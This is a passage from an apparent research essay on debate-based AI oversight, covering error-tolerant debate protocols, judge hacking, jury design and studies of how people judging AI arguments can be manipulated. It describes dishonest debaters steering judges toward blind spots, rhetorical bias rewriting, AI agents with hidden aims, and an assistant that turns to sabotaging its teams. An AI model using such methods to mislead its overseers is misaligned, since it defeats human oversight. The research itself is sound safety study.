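Bob can use his power to change the judge's answers to correct them as well as to falsify them. Suppose Alice is lying, and her case works only because H is wrong about certain questions. If G holds, Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers, and her case fails. If Alice is telling the truth, Bob can replace some correct answers with wrong ones, so she needs a case that still works when he does. If the debaters have unlimited ability, the result is an equilibrium in which Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

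Tolerating manipulated answers means that some true claims lose. H may already be wrong on an ε-fraction of questions, and Bob can spoil another ε-fraction, so a true claim is certain to win only if it can withstand wrong answers on a 2ε-fraction. If Alice loses, her claim is therefore unproven but not necessarily false. This makes the burden of proof important. If Alice has to show that a defence plan is safe, Bob can cause some safe plans to be rejected. If she has to show that a plan is dangerous, Bob can hide the one log line that proves it.

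### What Bob can do with a thousand answers

Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can rewrite 1,000 answers.

Alice claims that the heavy traffic on the mail server was a backup. Her case requires 40 particular log lines to all be harmless. Bob marks one of them and changes its answer to "suspicious", which defeats the claim and leaves him 999 more rewrites. Even if Alice needed only one of the 40 lines to be harmless, Bob could defeat the claim by rewriting all 40 answers.

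Alice then claims that the company's backup program sends nothing to outside addresses. The same program runs on 5,000 machines, and a correct reading of any one machine's record is enough to settle the matter. After Bob has chosen R, the protocol draws records at random and goes with the majority of the analyst's answers. Bob can spoil at most 1,000 of the 5,000, so each draw has a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer. A majority of 21 draws is then wrong about once in a thousand times, and a majority of 101 almost never. The size of the pool matters a great deal:

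| Interchangeable questions | Share that Bob can rewrite | Chance that a majority of 101 draws is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 67% | more than 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 40% | about 2% |
| 5,000 | 20% | about 1 in 100 billion |

If the analyst's own 1,000 mistakes also fall among the 5,000 records, and Bob spoils a different 1,000, then 40% of the answers are wrong. The majority answer from 101 draws is then wrong about 2% of the time, but with 1,001 draws the risk falls below one in a billion.

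Interchangeable questions also make it easy to repeat a mistake. If the analyst misreads one machine's record because she assumes every transfer at two in the morning is a backup, she will probably misread all 5,000. They make up 0.5% of the million questions, so G is false at ε = 0.1%. Developers could raise ε to 0.5%, but then Bob could rewrite all 5,000 answers and the claim would fail again. Alice is safer with several kinds of evidence, such as the firewall's records, the program's source code and the machines' own logs, so that no single misconception affects most of it.

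### A saved copy of Bob

In this example, R is a list of a million marks. Real questions are far too numerous for a debate to examine a complete list. Irving addresses this with *cross-examination*, in which one debater questions a saved copy of the other and the judge reads the answers. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, credits the idea to Barnes and Christiano, who had found that debaters could win through ambiguous language. A debater might use "routine" to mean scheduled traffic in one exchange and harmless traffic in the next. A copy saved before the second exchange can't adjust its definition to suit that exchange, so its answer can expose the switch.

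Irving calls the saved copy of Bob "Cliff", and uses it as the classifier:

1. The debaters receive the question in dispute.
2. The system saves Cliff. It can show Cliff any query and ask whether to reject it, and it resets Cliff after every answer.
3. The system draws questions from µ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a query that Cliff rejects, Bob decides the answer.

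Alice and Bob both continue from the point where the system saved Cliff's state, so both know what Cliff will do. The check in the third step takes little effort because it doesn't involve a person. In 100,000 sampled questions, Cliff rejects about 100 if he keeps to a limit of 0.1%, and about 200 if he rejects at double that rate.

The weakness is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, since he can't know which of countless questions the debate will reach. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate goes deeper. But different branches of a debate can lead to the same question, so there is no simple way to divide Bob's allowance among the branches.

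### Ordinary questions and the questions that debaters bring

Everything so far depends on µ, which Irving points out could be either of two very different distributions. The *natural* distribution might be the questions that people normally receive. The *induced* distribution consists of the questions that reach the human at the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well.

Suppose 1,000 of the million natural questions involve log entries that give the reader urgent instructions, and the analyst gets all of these wrong and the rest right. On the natural distribution, she is right 99.9% of the time. If trained debaters steer their disputes toward such entries until 90% of the questions she sees involve them, the same analyst is wrong 90% of the time.

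If developers measure Bob's limit against the induced distribution, he can reject only one in a thousand of the questions she receives, which is far too few. If they measure it against the natural distribution, he can reject all 1,000 bad questions, and the protection works. But other strange questions are also very rare in the natural distribution, so rejecting them would use up almost none of his limit. True claims about unfamiliar matters would then tend to lose, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to supervise new research.

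In practice, developers can also determine the induced distribution from the behaviour of the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. With either choice, G is still an assumption about people that someone has to justify.

### Debaters who can't find every error

The equilibrium also assumes that Alice and Bob can find any argument and any set of errors. If the debaters are limited, the equilibrium can account only for sets of errors that have an efficient description, such as "everything that looks like a nightly backup". A thousand unrelated mistakes are hard to describe, and Alice may have the advantage in that case because she has to find only one of them, while Bob has to cover whichever one she finds. Irving's intuition was that something meaningful would still hold for limited debaters, but he wasn't confident.

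A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) described a recursive debate protocol meant to prevent obfuscated arguments, in which a lie rests on a flaw too well hidden to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that such protocols will probably only approximate the full computation, so they need *stability*, meaning that small changes in the inputs don't drastically change the result. Prover-estimator debate may also miss truths that people can know only by learning from many examples, as Dai's translator learned French. Cross-examination avoids that problem, and the sketch expresses the hope that future protocols will combine the two. UK AISI considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in some way.

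### Setting the error rate

Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team with more expertise and time. If they also know µ, they can compare these answers with the ordinary ones to learn something about ε. He also suggested that developers could instead raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little. He said that this option "isn't amazing", but he expected developers to have to set many safety parameters this way.

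The first reply is better. If the correct answers were known, 3,000 random questions without a mistake would be enough for 95% confidence that the analyst errs on less than 0.1% of such questions. Christiano wanted to rule out attacks among a hundred million queries, whereas G needs far fewer test questions because it tolerates rare errors. However, a careful team can reveal only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the analyst. The second reply measures how much caution developers can accept, which need not be related to how often she is wrong. If they settle on 0.1% and her true rate is 1%, the guarantee doesn't hold.

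Little research addresses the gap. The safety case sketch lists as an open challenge what level of systematic error would be "low enough", and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the properties of the human judgments used in alignment "strikingly under-examined" in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Another reader of Irving's post thought a single error rate was too crude. Tiredness produces mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes in a direction somebody chose.

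Dai also doubted that many claims would have robust arguments, and offered an analogy in which an oracle replaces the human. The oracle can always tell whether a program will eventually halt, which no computer program can do for every possible program. Alice has to show whether some program T halts, and µ gives all programs equal weight. Only a tiny fraction of programs have anything to do with T, so Bob can rewrite every relevant answer. Alice will then struggle unless she can prove the result without the oracle.

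Irving's reply addressed ε but not the analogy. The same difficulty arises whenever µ is broad. If the million questions cover the company's whole business and only 800 concern the mail server, a limit of 0.1% lets Bob rewrite all 800 answers, and no claim about the mail server that depends on the analyst's answers can survive. Developers could help Alice by restricting µ to those 800 questions, because the same limit wouldn't then allow Bob even one rewrite. But G would then require the analyst to be right about all 800, and someone who errs on 0.1% of all questions might err on all the questions about one server.

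### Living with mistakes instead of removing them

After a debate with Bob's rule, the analyst is as easy to fool as before. Irving's protocol limits the effect of errors on the outcome, but repeating it does not lower ε. Security amplification, by contrast, is meant to make attacks harder to find with every round.

In return, the analyst can read a whole log entry or email instead of tiny messages, so she keeps the judgment that Dai and Saunders feared the copies would lose. Developers also only need a limit on how often she errs, provided they measure it on the right questions. They don't have to show that every dangerous question splits into safer ones.

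The protocol protects against less, though. In Irving's model, H has no memory, so an argument that turns the analyst against her colleagues spoils only one answer, but a real person would remember the argument. Developers could use a new judge for each question, but the rules wouldn't stop a judge from leaving the debate and opening the firewall. Christiano's definition of an attack covers that behaviour, but Irving's definition of an error does not.

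The two ideas could work together. If a group of copies answered leaf questions with fewer mistakes than one analyst, Bob would need a smaller allowance, and more true claims would survive. A jury of different people might do the same more simply.

### Steering toward a blind spot, and the case for juries

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analysed how judge hacking works in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they showed that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. In a talk on the same subject, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris explained that debaters can steer the argument toward the judge's blind spots.

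In a recursive debate, a debater splits each disputed claim into smaller ones until only a leaf question is left. If the main claim is false, at least one of the claims offered to prove it must also be false, so an honest opponent can trace the falsehood to a leaf. But the dishonest debater decides how to divide each claim, and can therefore influence which leaf is false. For example, a debater falsely claiming that the network is clean could place the false step in the firewall's records, which the analyst judging the debate reads well, or in the purpose of a 2 a.m. transfer, which she is more likely to misjudge. If she misjudges it, she rules for the dishonest debater even though the honest one led her to the right leaf.

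If the judge errs on 0.1% of leaf questions and a dishonest debater can frame the final dispute in 5,000 independent ways, there is a 99.3% chance that she would get at least one of them wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial that judges are accurate on the worst claims an adversary can reach, as well as on average ones.

They suggest that diverse juries could reduce the danger. Suppose three jurors are each independently wrong on 1,000 of the million questions. Any two will share about one mistake, so the majority will be wrong on only about three questions, and Bob's allowance could shrink from 1,000 answers to three. But if the jurors are all wrong on the same 1,000 questions, the majority will be wrong on them too, and Voudouris warns that a vote can even amplify a bias the jurors share.

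Real jurors fall somewhere in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of AI judges, describes the in-between cases with a standard formula. Each question has its own probability q that a juror gets it right, and q varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1),

where p is a juror's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between jurors' errors. For p = 2/3 and ρ = 1/4, the parameters are 2 and 1. Three jurors are then right 70% of the time, and no jury of any size can do better than 75%, because on a quarter of the questions most potential jurors would be wrong. If their errors were independent, three jurors would reach 74% and 101 would reach more than 99.9%. Three independent jurors are therefore nearly as good as an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of only a quarter.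 Juries made up of copies of one AI judge had correlations as high as 0.97 in the study.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata also asked whether jurors' votes should be weighted by confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether juries should include both people and AI systems. Discussion could help a juror who spots a trick warn the others, but it also lets a juror who falls for it mislead them. Carro and colleagues have since tested several kinds of jury, but their debaters defended fixed statements and didn't look for the jurors' weak points.

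Classical jury theory, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, assumes that jurors form their opinions independently and that their votes carry information, so every extra vote for a verdict makes it more credible. That can change if someone may have captured the jurors. The essay *when consensus acquits* considers this case and discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court in which a unanimous vote to convict freed the accused. Suppose twelve honest jurors each have an 80% chance of answering a hard leaf question correctly. They will all agree only about 7% of the time. If a debater captures the whole jury in 1% of cases, a unanimous verdict raises the probability of capture to about 13%, so unanimity on a hard question may be a reason to call another jury.

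### Twenty bits of attention

Using twelve jurors for each judgment takes twelve times as much human work as using one, so the number of judgments a debate needs matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly, and finds that this number is very small.

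Suppose the dispute is about the output of a computer circuit with s gates, each of which combines two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to locate the gate and 3 to check it.

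The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. This class, PSPACE/poly, roughly covers problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, if it also gets a limited amount of advice for each input size. For all of these problems, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input of a million bits requires reading around 20. If every bit of the input matters, the judge can't get by with far fewer, even by choosing at random which ones to read.

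The outcome then depends on those few bits. In the proof the judge never misreads anything, but a single misreading at the gate Bob names would reverse the verdict. One mistake among a thousand lines may not matter in ordinary checking, but in an efficient debate the judge checks only one line, which the debaters choose, and a dishonest debater will try to make it one she gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters of unlimited ability, and leave open how the count changes when the judge has to consult human values as well as check logic.

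Protecting against mistakes doesn't have to take much more of the analyst's time. In the backup program example, Alice could predict the analyst's answers for all 101 records and write down the majority answer. Bob could challenge any prediction, and the analyst would read only that record. If Alice predicted well, her list would include the analyst's mistakes, and the majority answer would be right despite them. Alice could still lose the debate if the analyst made a random slip on the one record she read, so the analyst should answer several times. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) handles noisy human answers this way. The number of samples the judge takes grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the computation is to small changes in the oracle's probabilities.

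Each debate needs so few judgments that developers can make them carefully. Twelve jurors could spend two hours each on the decisive leaf, for a total of 24 hours of work. But a million training debates would then take 24 million hours, or about 12,000 working years, so a model that predicts the jurors' answers would have to judge most of the debates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore requires two limits, one on the humans' systematic errors and one on the simulated judges' systematic departures from the humans. If the jury is wrong on 0.1% of questions and the simulation departs from it on another 0.4%, the judge in training may be wrong on 0.5%. Bob then needs 5,000 rewrites, enough to defeat the claim about the backup program.

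## How far people can be manipulated when judging AI arguments

Irving's protocol requires a limit on how often people err, and Christiano's plan requires a first judge who is already hard to manipulate. Christiano thinks a careful person is secure enough, but nobody has measured how often a message would manipulate such a person. Several teams have, however, tried to mislead people who were judging arguments, looking at pictures or playing simple games.

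### Tilting a debate about a crime

In the most direct test, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), language models debated four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. Each spoke three times, to set the scene, make the accusation and answer the other side. The rules forbade inventing evidence.

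The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known bias. Some versions relied on anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Others were longer, used logical fallacies, or added technical language that contributed nothing to the case. The researchers used each of these four methods to favor the culprit's accuser in some debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in others, and wrote two versions for each side. With the four originals, this gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

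Liu and colleagues paid 400 people to read one debate each and name the culprit, with a bonus for the right answer. They discarded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. For the remaining 369, they fitted the model

logit P(A) = α + βX,

where P(A) is the chance that a reader sides with debater A, and X is 1 if the rewriting favours A, −1 if it favours the opponent and 0 if the debate is an original. The rewriting shifted votes toward the side it favoured by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This is the shift in one direction, so moving the rewriting from one debater to the other changed the vote by about 17 points.

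Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, followed by anchoring (9.2), jargon (7.2) and fallacies (7.1). None of these effects is statistically significant alone, because each estimate depends on only about a fifth of the readers. The study is good evidence that this general sort of rhetoric works, but it can't show which kind works best.

Six AI judges read each rewritten debate before any person did, and the researchers kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the favoured side and none moved away. A random sample of rhetorical tricks would probably have had less effect on people. But an attacker who could screen tricks on people, or on an accurate model of them, might do better than one who screened them on AI judges.

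The other debater was also at a disadvantage because its speeches were kept unchanged from the original debate, so it never replied to the rewritten argument. A debater who could quote the trick and explain it might have undone part of the shift. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well readers resist rhetoric than of how well debate protects them.

After giving a verdict, readers said whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30% of those who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the biased side. Of these readers, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of those who didn't identify it. Noticing manipulation may help people resist it, but people who had already voted against a side may also have been more likely to call it biased.

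Readers named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% when that accuser spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this difference, because each story kept the same order in every version. The two figures therefore come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier to solve.

Either way, readers were right only about half the time, and undecided people are easy to sway. In the fitted model, the rewriting multiplied the odds of a vote for the favoured side by about 1.4. The same effect on an expert who normally errs on 1% of questions would raise her error rate to about 1.4%.

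### A lone adviser with a false argument

An AI system may sway people much more when nobody argues back. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that the researchers had picked at random, so it often had to defend a false claim.

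In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge still gave the right answer afterwards only 49% of the time. True arguments were more persuasive. Judges who began with the wrong answer accepted a correct adviser's case 75% of the time.

Many of the judges whose minds the adviser changed may not have known the right answer to begin with. The judges' initial accuracy was about 63%, which is what people would score on true-or-false questions if they knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. In that case, more than half of their right answers were lucky guesses.

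An opposing debater made judges much harder to mislead. Judges with mainstream views abandoned about 13% of their right answers during debates, but 60% when a lone adviser argued for a falsehood. Over all sessions, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the lone adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Strong initial confidence protected judges only partially. Those who were at least 70% sure of a right answer still abandoned it in 13% of debates and 27% of sessions with an adviser.

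Carro and colleagues found a similar difference on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft policy. They ran five experiments with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a lone adviser. Because the debate group started lower, the nine-point difference in final scores is a fairer measure of the benefit than the difference in how much each group's accuracy changed.

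These results support debate rather than any plan in which the analyst hears only one side. In meta-execution, no one is assigned to argue against her. She depends on other copies of herself to raise objections, and those copies share her beliefs.

### Looking for mistakes and finding support

A judge can go wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead her. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers told them that most but not all of the answers were correct. The actual share was 75%. For each question, participants estimated which of two answers was right, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final estimate.

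The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although they moved further toward correct answers than toward incorrect ones. Their final accuracy was 74%, so they would have done as well by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking, and this group scored 73%. Experts who reviewed the lists for the twelve wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

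Many participants treated not finding a contradiction as confirmation. One, who became surer of a wrong answer, wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". The analyst could make the same mistake with the 2 a.m. traffic. If an AI system calls it a backup, she may look up when backups usually run, find that they run at night, and feel that she has checked the claim. Spending more time on the same kind of checking wouldn't help her.

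A dishonest system can exploit this kind of error by earning trust with many correct answers and giving its one false answer when it matters. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple forms of help and that expert judges might do better. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the participants who talked with the model least were right most often. These participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which would give no protection once the model could answer every question better than they could.

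### Judges in groups

Voudouris, Witte and Akata had argued in theory for diverse juries, and Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury on real people. They grouped individual verdicts into simulated votes, and in other sessions let people discuss the question:

| Arrangement | Accuracy before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
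| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Two to four people who discuss the case | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person who discusses it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. Discussion added almost nothing to what people had already learned from the debate. Weighting the votes seems to have helped a little because confident judges were right more often. Confidence was still not a safe guide, since a quarter of the most confident 28% of verdicts were wrong.

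Panels of AI judges did worse. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did expanding a panel from three judges to seven. When every judge was a copy of the same model, discussion tended to spread the majority's view whether or not it was true. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

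Panels of seven that mixed different models and personas improved during discussion, from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. The result still suggests a problem for Christiano's group of copies, which has no variety. The copies would rely on discussion in conditions where, at least for AI models, discussion made a wrong majority harder to correct.

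### Changing minds outside a debate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI systems can move people's political opinions. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 issues. A conversation with a leading model moved people about ten points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and a 200-word written message moved them about seven. Around 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

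The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. In the most persuasive conditions, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet instructing a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, more than people could check in a nine-minute conversation.

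These figures don't measure how often people would accept a false answer, because a change of opinion about a policy isn't necessarily a mistake. They suggest that a limit on message length would help, since it restricts the number of claims a reader has to take on trust. But a couple of hundred words still produced about two thirds of the effect.

Persuasion also depends on getting people to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved people's views by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500,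 the stealth chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

About 40% of the people in the covert group never reached a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average shift would be only about 0.06 standard deviations, so a few passing remarks seem to be weak persuasion. An overseer's situation is closer to the open conversation, because her job is to read an AI system's arguments and she can't ignore them or change the subject.

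Christiano also worries about what a manipulated person might do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI changed people's political behaviour as well as their attitudes. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) found, in a trial with 233 people, that AI agents with a hidden aim could sway decisions about purchases and personal conflicts. Agents that also used established psychological tactics were no more effective. A developer therefore can't rule out manipulation by checking that nobody has taught a model how to manipulate. However, choosing a product or supporting a petition is a much less drastic step than turning against one's colleagues.

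### Attackers who practise on a model

An attacker would want to test messages before sending them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a mild version of this. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models and 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones.

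Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, went further, but in much simpler settings. In one of their games, players repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a reward. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people, trained an adversary to steer that network towards a target square, and then tested the adversary on 157 new players. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it controlled the timing. People chose the target square 70% of the time.

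The adversary's success depended on an accurate model of its victims. When the researchers instead trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, it steered their simulated people to the target only 58% of the time. Other adversaries influenced people in an investment game and in a test of attention, where the average number of errors in 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7. The players in these experiments had no warning and did not have to judge arguments.

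*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes a similar pattern in teams. An AI assistant helped 25 teams honestly for ten rounds and then tried to lower their scores. The 13 teams whose attacker used a machine-learned model clearly did worse than their earlier rounds predicted. For the 12 whose attacker used a hand-built cognitive model, the drop could have been due to chance.

Pictures altered to fool computer vision models can also mislead people who see them only briefly. Researchers had long known that tiny alterations could make a computer mistake a school bus for an ostrich, but most people assumed that human vision was immune. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) was the first thorough test of that assumption. The researchers altered pictures to fool ten computer vision models and showed them to 38 people for about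 63 milliseconds each. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong one of two categories, such as dog for a picture of a cat.

Later work questioned how similarly people and machines respond to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that their agreement was weak, often reflected guesses based on features such as colour, and dropped to near chance under stricter conditions. But *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that alterations still biased people's choices by about four to six points when they could compare two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. An effect of that size might suggest that human vision has only minor weaknesses.

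Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They used a vision model trained to resist small alterations, which made it a better model of human sight. Guided by this model, they changed pictures by an amount that researchers had thought too small to affect what people see. About 90% of the time, viewers no longer reported the original category. When the team targeted one of nine categories, viewers chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size guided by an ordinary vision model had almost no effect.

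Human eyesight didn't change between these experiments, but the later attackers had a better model of it. Earlier failures to fool people were therefore poor evidence of how secure people were. Failures to mislead people with arguments may be poor evidence too, since nobody has yet searched for misleading arguments with an equally good model of a careful reader.

The comparison may not hold. Viewers in this experiment saw each picture for only 0.2 seconds, though the results were similar for times up to 0.8 seconds. An altered picture of a dog may also contain real features of a cat, in which case "cat" is not entirely a mistake. A picture can be changed slightly in thousands of places at once, whereas a changed word is usually visible and often changes the meaning. A reader can also stop, reread a sentence and ask why it is there.

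### Why a shift of a few points isn't yet an attack

A rewriting that changes about 9% of votes is too unreliable to count as an attack in Christiano's sense. But the average can hide an attack, because a rewriting that fools everyone in a few debates and no one in the rest could produce the same shift as one with a slight effect in all of them.

The detective experiment can't distinguish these cases. The plan assigned only five readers to each rewritten debate. Since nearly 59% of readers chose the favoured side, about four of the 64 rewritten debates would get a unanimous vote for that side by chance. Even if the researchers could show that none of the 64 was an attack, the true rate among similar debates might be as high as one in 20. Christiano estimated that a briefed person could safely rely on 10⁸ random queries, which concerns a rate millions of times lower.

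A small shift in jurors' judgments may still be enough to make a jury reach the wrong verdict. Suppose that 55% of potential jurors would judge a difficult question correctly, and a trick lowers this to 46%. If 101 jurors vote independently, the chance that the majority is right falls from 84% to 21%. The trick usually changes the verdict even though most jurors vote as they would have without it. A large jury is therefore a good defence when well over half of potential jurors would judge correctly, but it is dangerous on close questions, which a dishonest debater would seek out.

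The participants were also very unlike the overseer Christiano has in mind. Many earned a few dollars for fifteen minutes' work on an unfamiliar subject, and nobody had told them what tricks to expect. A security analyst reading her own company's logs should be harder to mislead, but we don't know by how much. The freelancers who spent weeks checking GPT-4's answers show that time and effort alone are not enough.

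Together, the experiments cast some doubt on Christiano's starting assumption but do not refute it. People who know little about a subject and hear only one side are easy to mislead. Nobody has found an argument that reliably makes a well-informed, forewarned person give a wrong answer, although nobody has published a serious search for one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would use experts in their own field, on questions they answer correctly 99% of the time when nobody interferes. Colleagues would first brief the experts on every form of manipulation they know. An AI system would then write arguments for wrong answers, and a model trained on the experts' past judgments would choose the argument most likely to persuade them from ten, a thousand or a million candidates. Half the experts would also read an opponent's reply.

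Each winning argument would go to at least 20 experts who had never seen it and whose judgments had not helped to train the model. If such experts get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, three or more errors among 20 would happen by chance about once in a thousand trials. With five readers for each argument, as in the detective experiment, an attack that works on a third of all experts would have a 13% chance of fooling none of the five, so the researchers could miss it.

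The most useful result would be how quickly the failure rate rises as the search grows. If the best of a million arguments fools only slightly more experts than the best of ten, careful people may well be secure enough for Christiano's plan. If every increase in the size of the search fools noticeably more of them, his first judge is already too weak for the searches he wants to make safe. The same procedure should also select arguments for correct answers, because an expert who rejected every persuasive argument would be impossible to manipulate but useless as an overseer.

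Christiano counts more than wrong answers as bad behaviour. Researchers can't ethically try to turn people against their colleagues, but they could use a harmless substitute. For example, the experts could promise to report any message that asks them to keep a secret from the experimenters, and the AI system could try to talk them out of reporting it. Someone who hadn't read the messages would have to check whether the reports arrived.

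## Whether splitting a judgment into pieces protects it in practice

An attacker who can mislead a careful expert might still fail against a group in which nobody reads the whole message. Christiano thought that experiments could soon test this, because people can play the copies in meta-execution, his scheme in which copies of an agent judge a message through small pieces and unopened pointers. In 2016 he suggested having people judge arguments this way and checking whether they did at least as well as people who read the arguments directly. He also suggested testing whether a group could make decisions without any member encountering a chosen simple idea, even when someone had designed the input to bring it up.

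The test with a forbidden idea comes closer to measuring security. Suppose the idea is a lighthouse, and an attacker describes a tall tower on a rock with a lamp at the top, hoping that someone in the group will put the parts together and think "lighthouse". If the group can work out where the tower stands and who looks after it without anyone thinking of the word, it might also be able to handle an idea that would turn its readers against each other.

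Christiano spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project. The experience made him much more optimistic that people can reason this way, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming in the short term. He reported no measurements. Nobody appears to have published results from the forbidden-idea test with a determined attacker, for either people or AI models.

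### Ten minutes each

Ought's experiments began with the more basic question of whether people can do intellectual work in small pieces at all. Ought (2018) built Mosaic, a web app in which people answer a question by passing subquestions to others, and a simpler project called Relay. In Relay, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them.

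The teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading it. Players made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder, because it often required understanding the whole problem. Relay had no attacker, so it provides evidence about how dividing work affects efficiency but not about security.

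### A liar who has read the whole review

In March 2019, Ought switched from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces, because any interesting task had required an enormous number of subtasks and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The new setup also allowed for an attacker.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the closest thing to Christiano's adversarial test. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review, or roughly 110 words. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, one honestly and the other to trick the judge. Neither could lie about the review's exact wording or where a quotation appeared in it.

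The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. The experts again gave an honest answer and a malicious one to each question, and a new judge with the same reading limit had to choose between them. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything. If every judge used all six questions, three levels of questions would need 258 further judgments.

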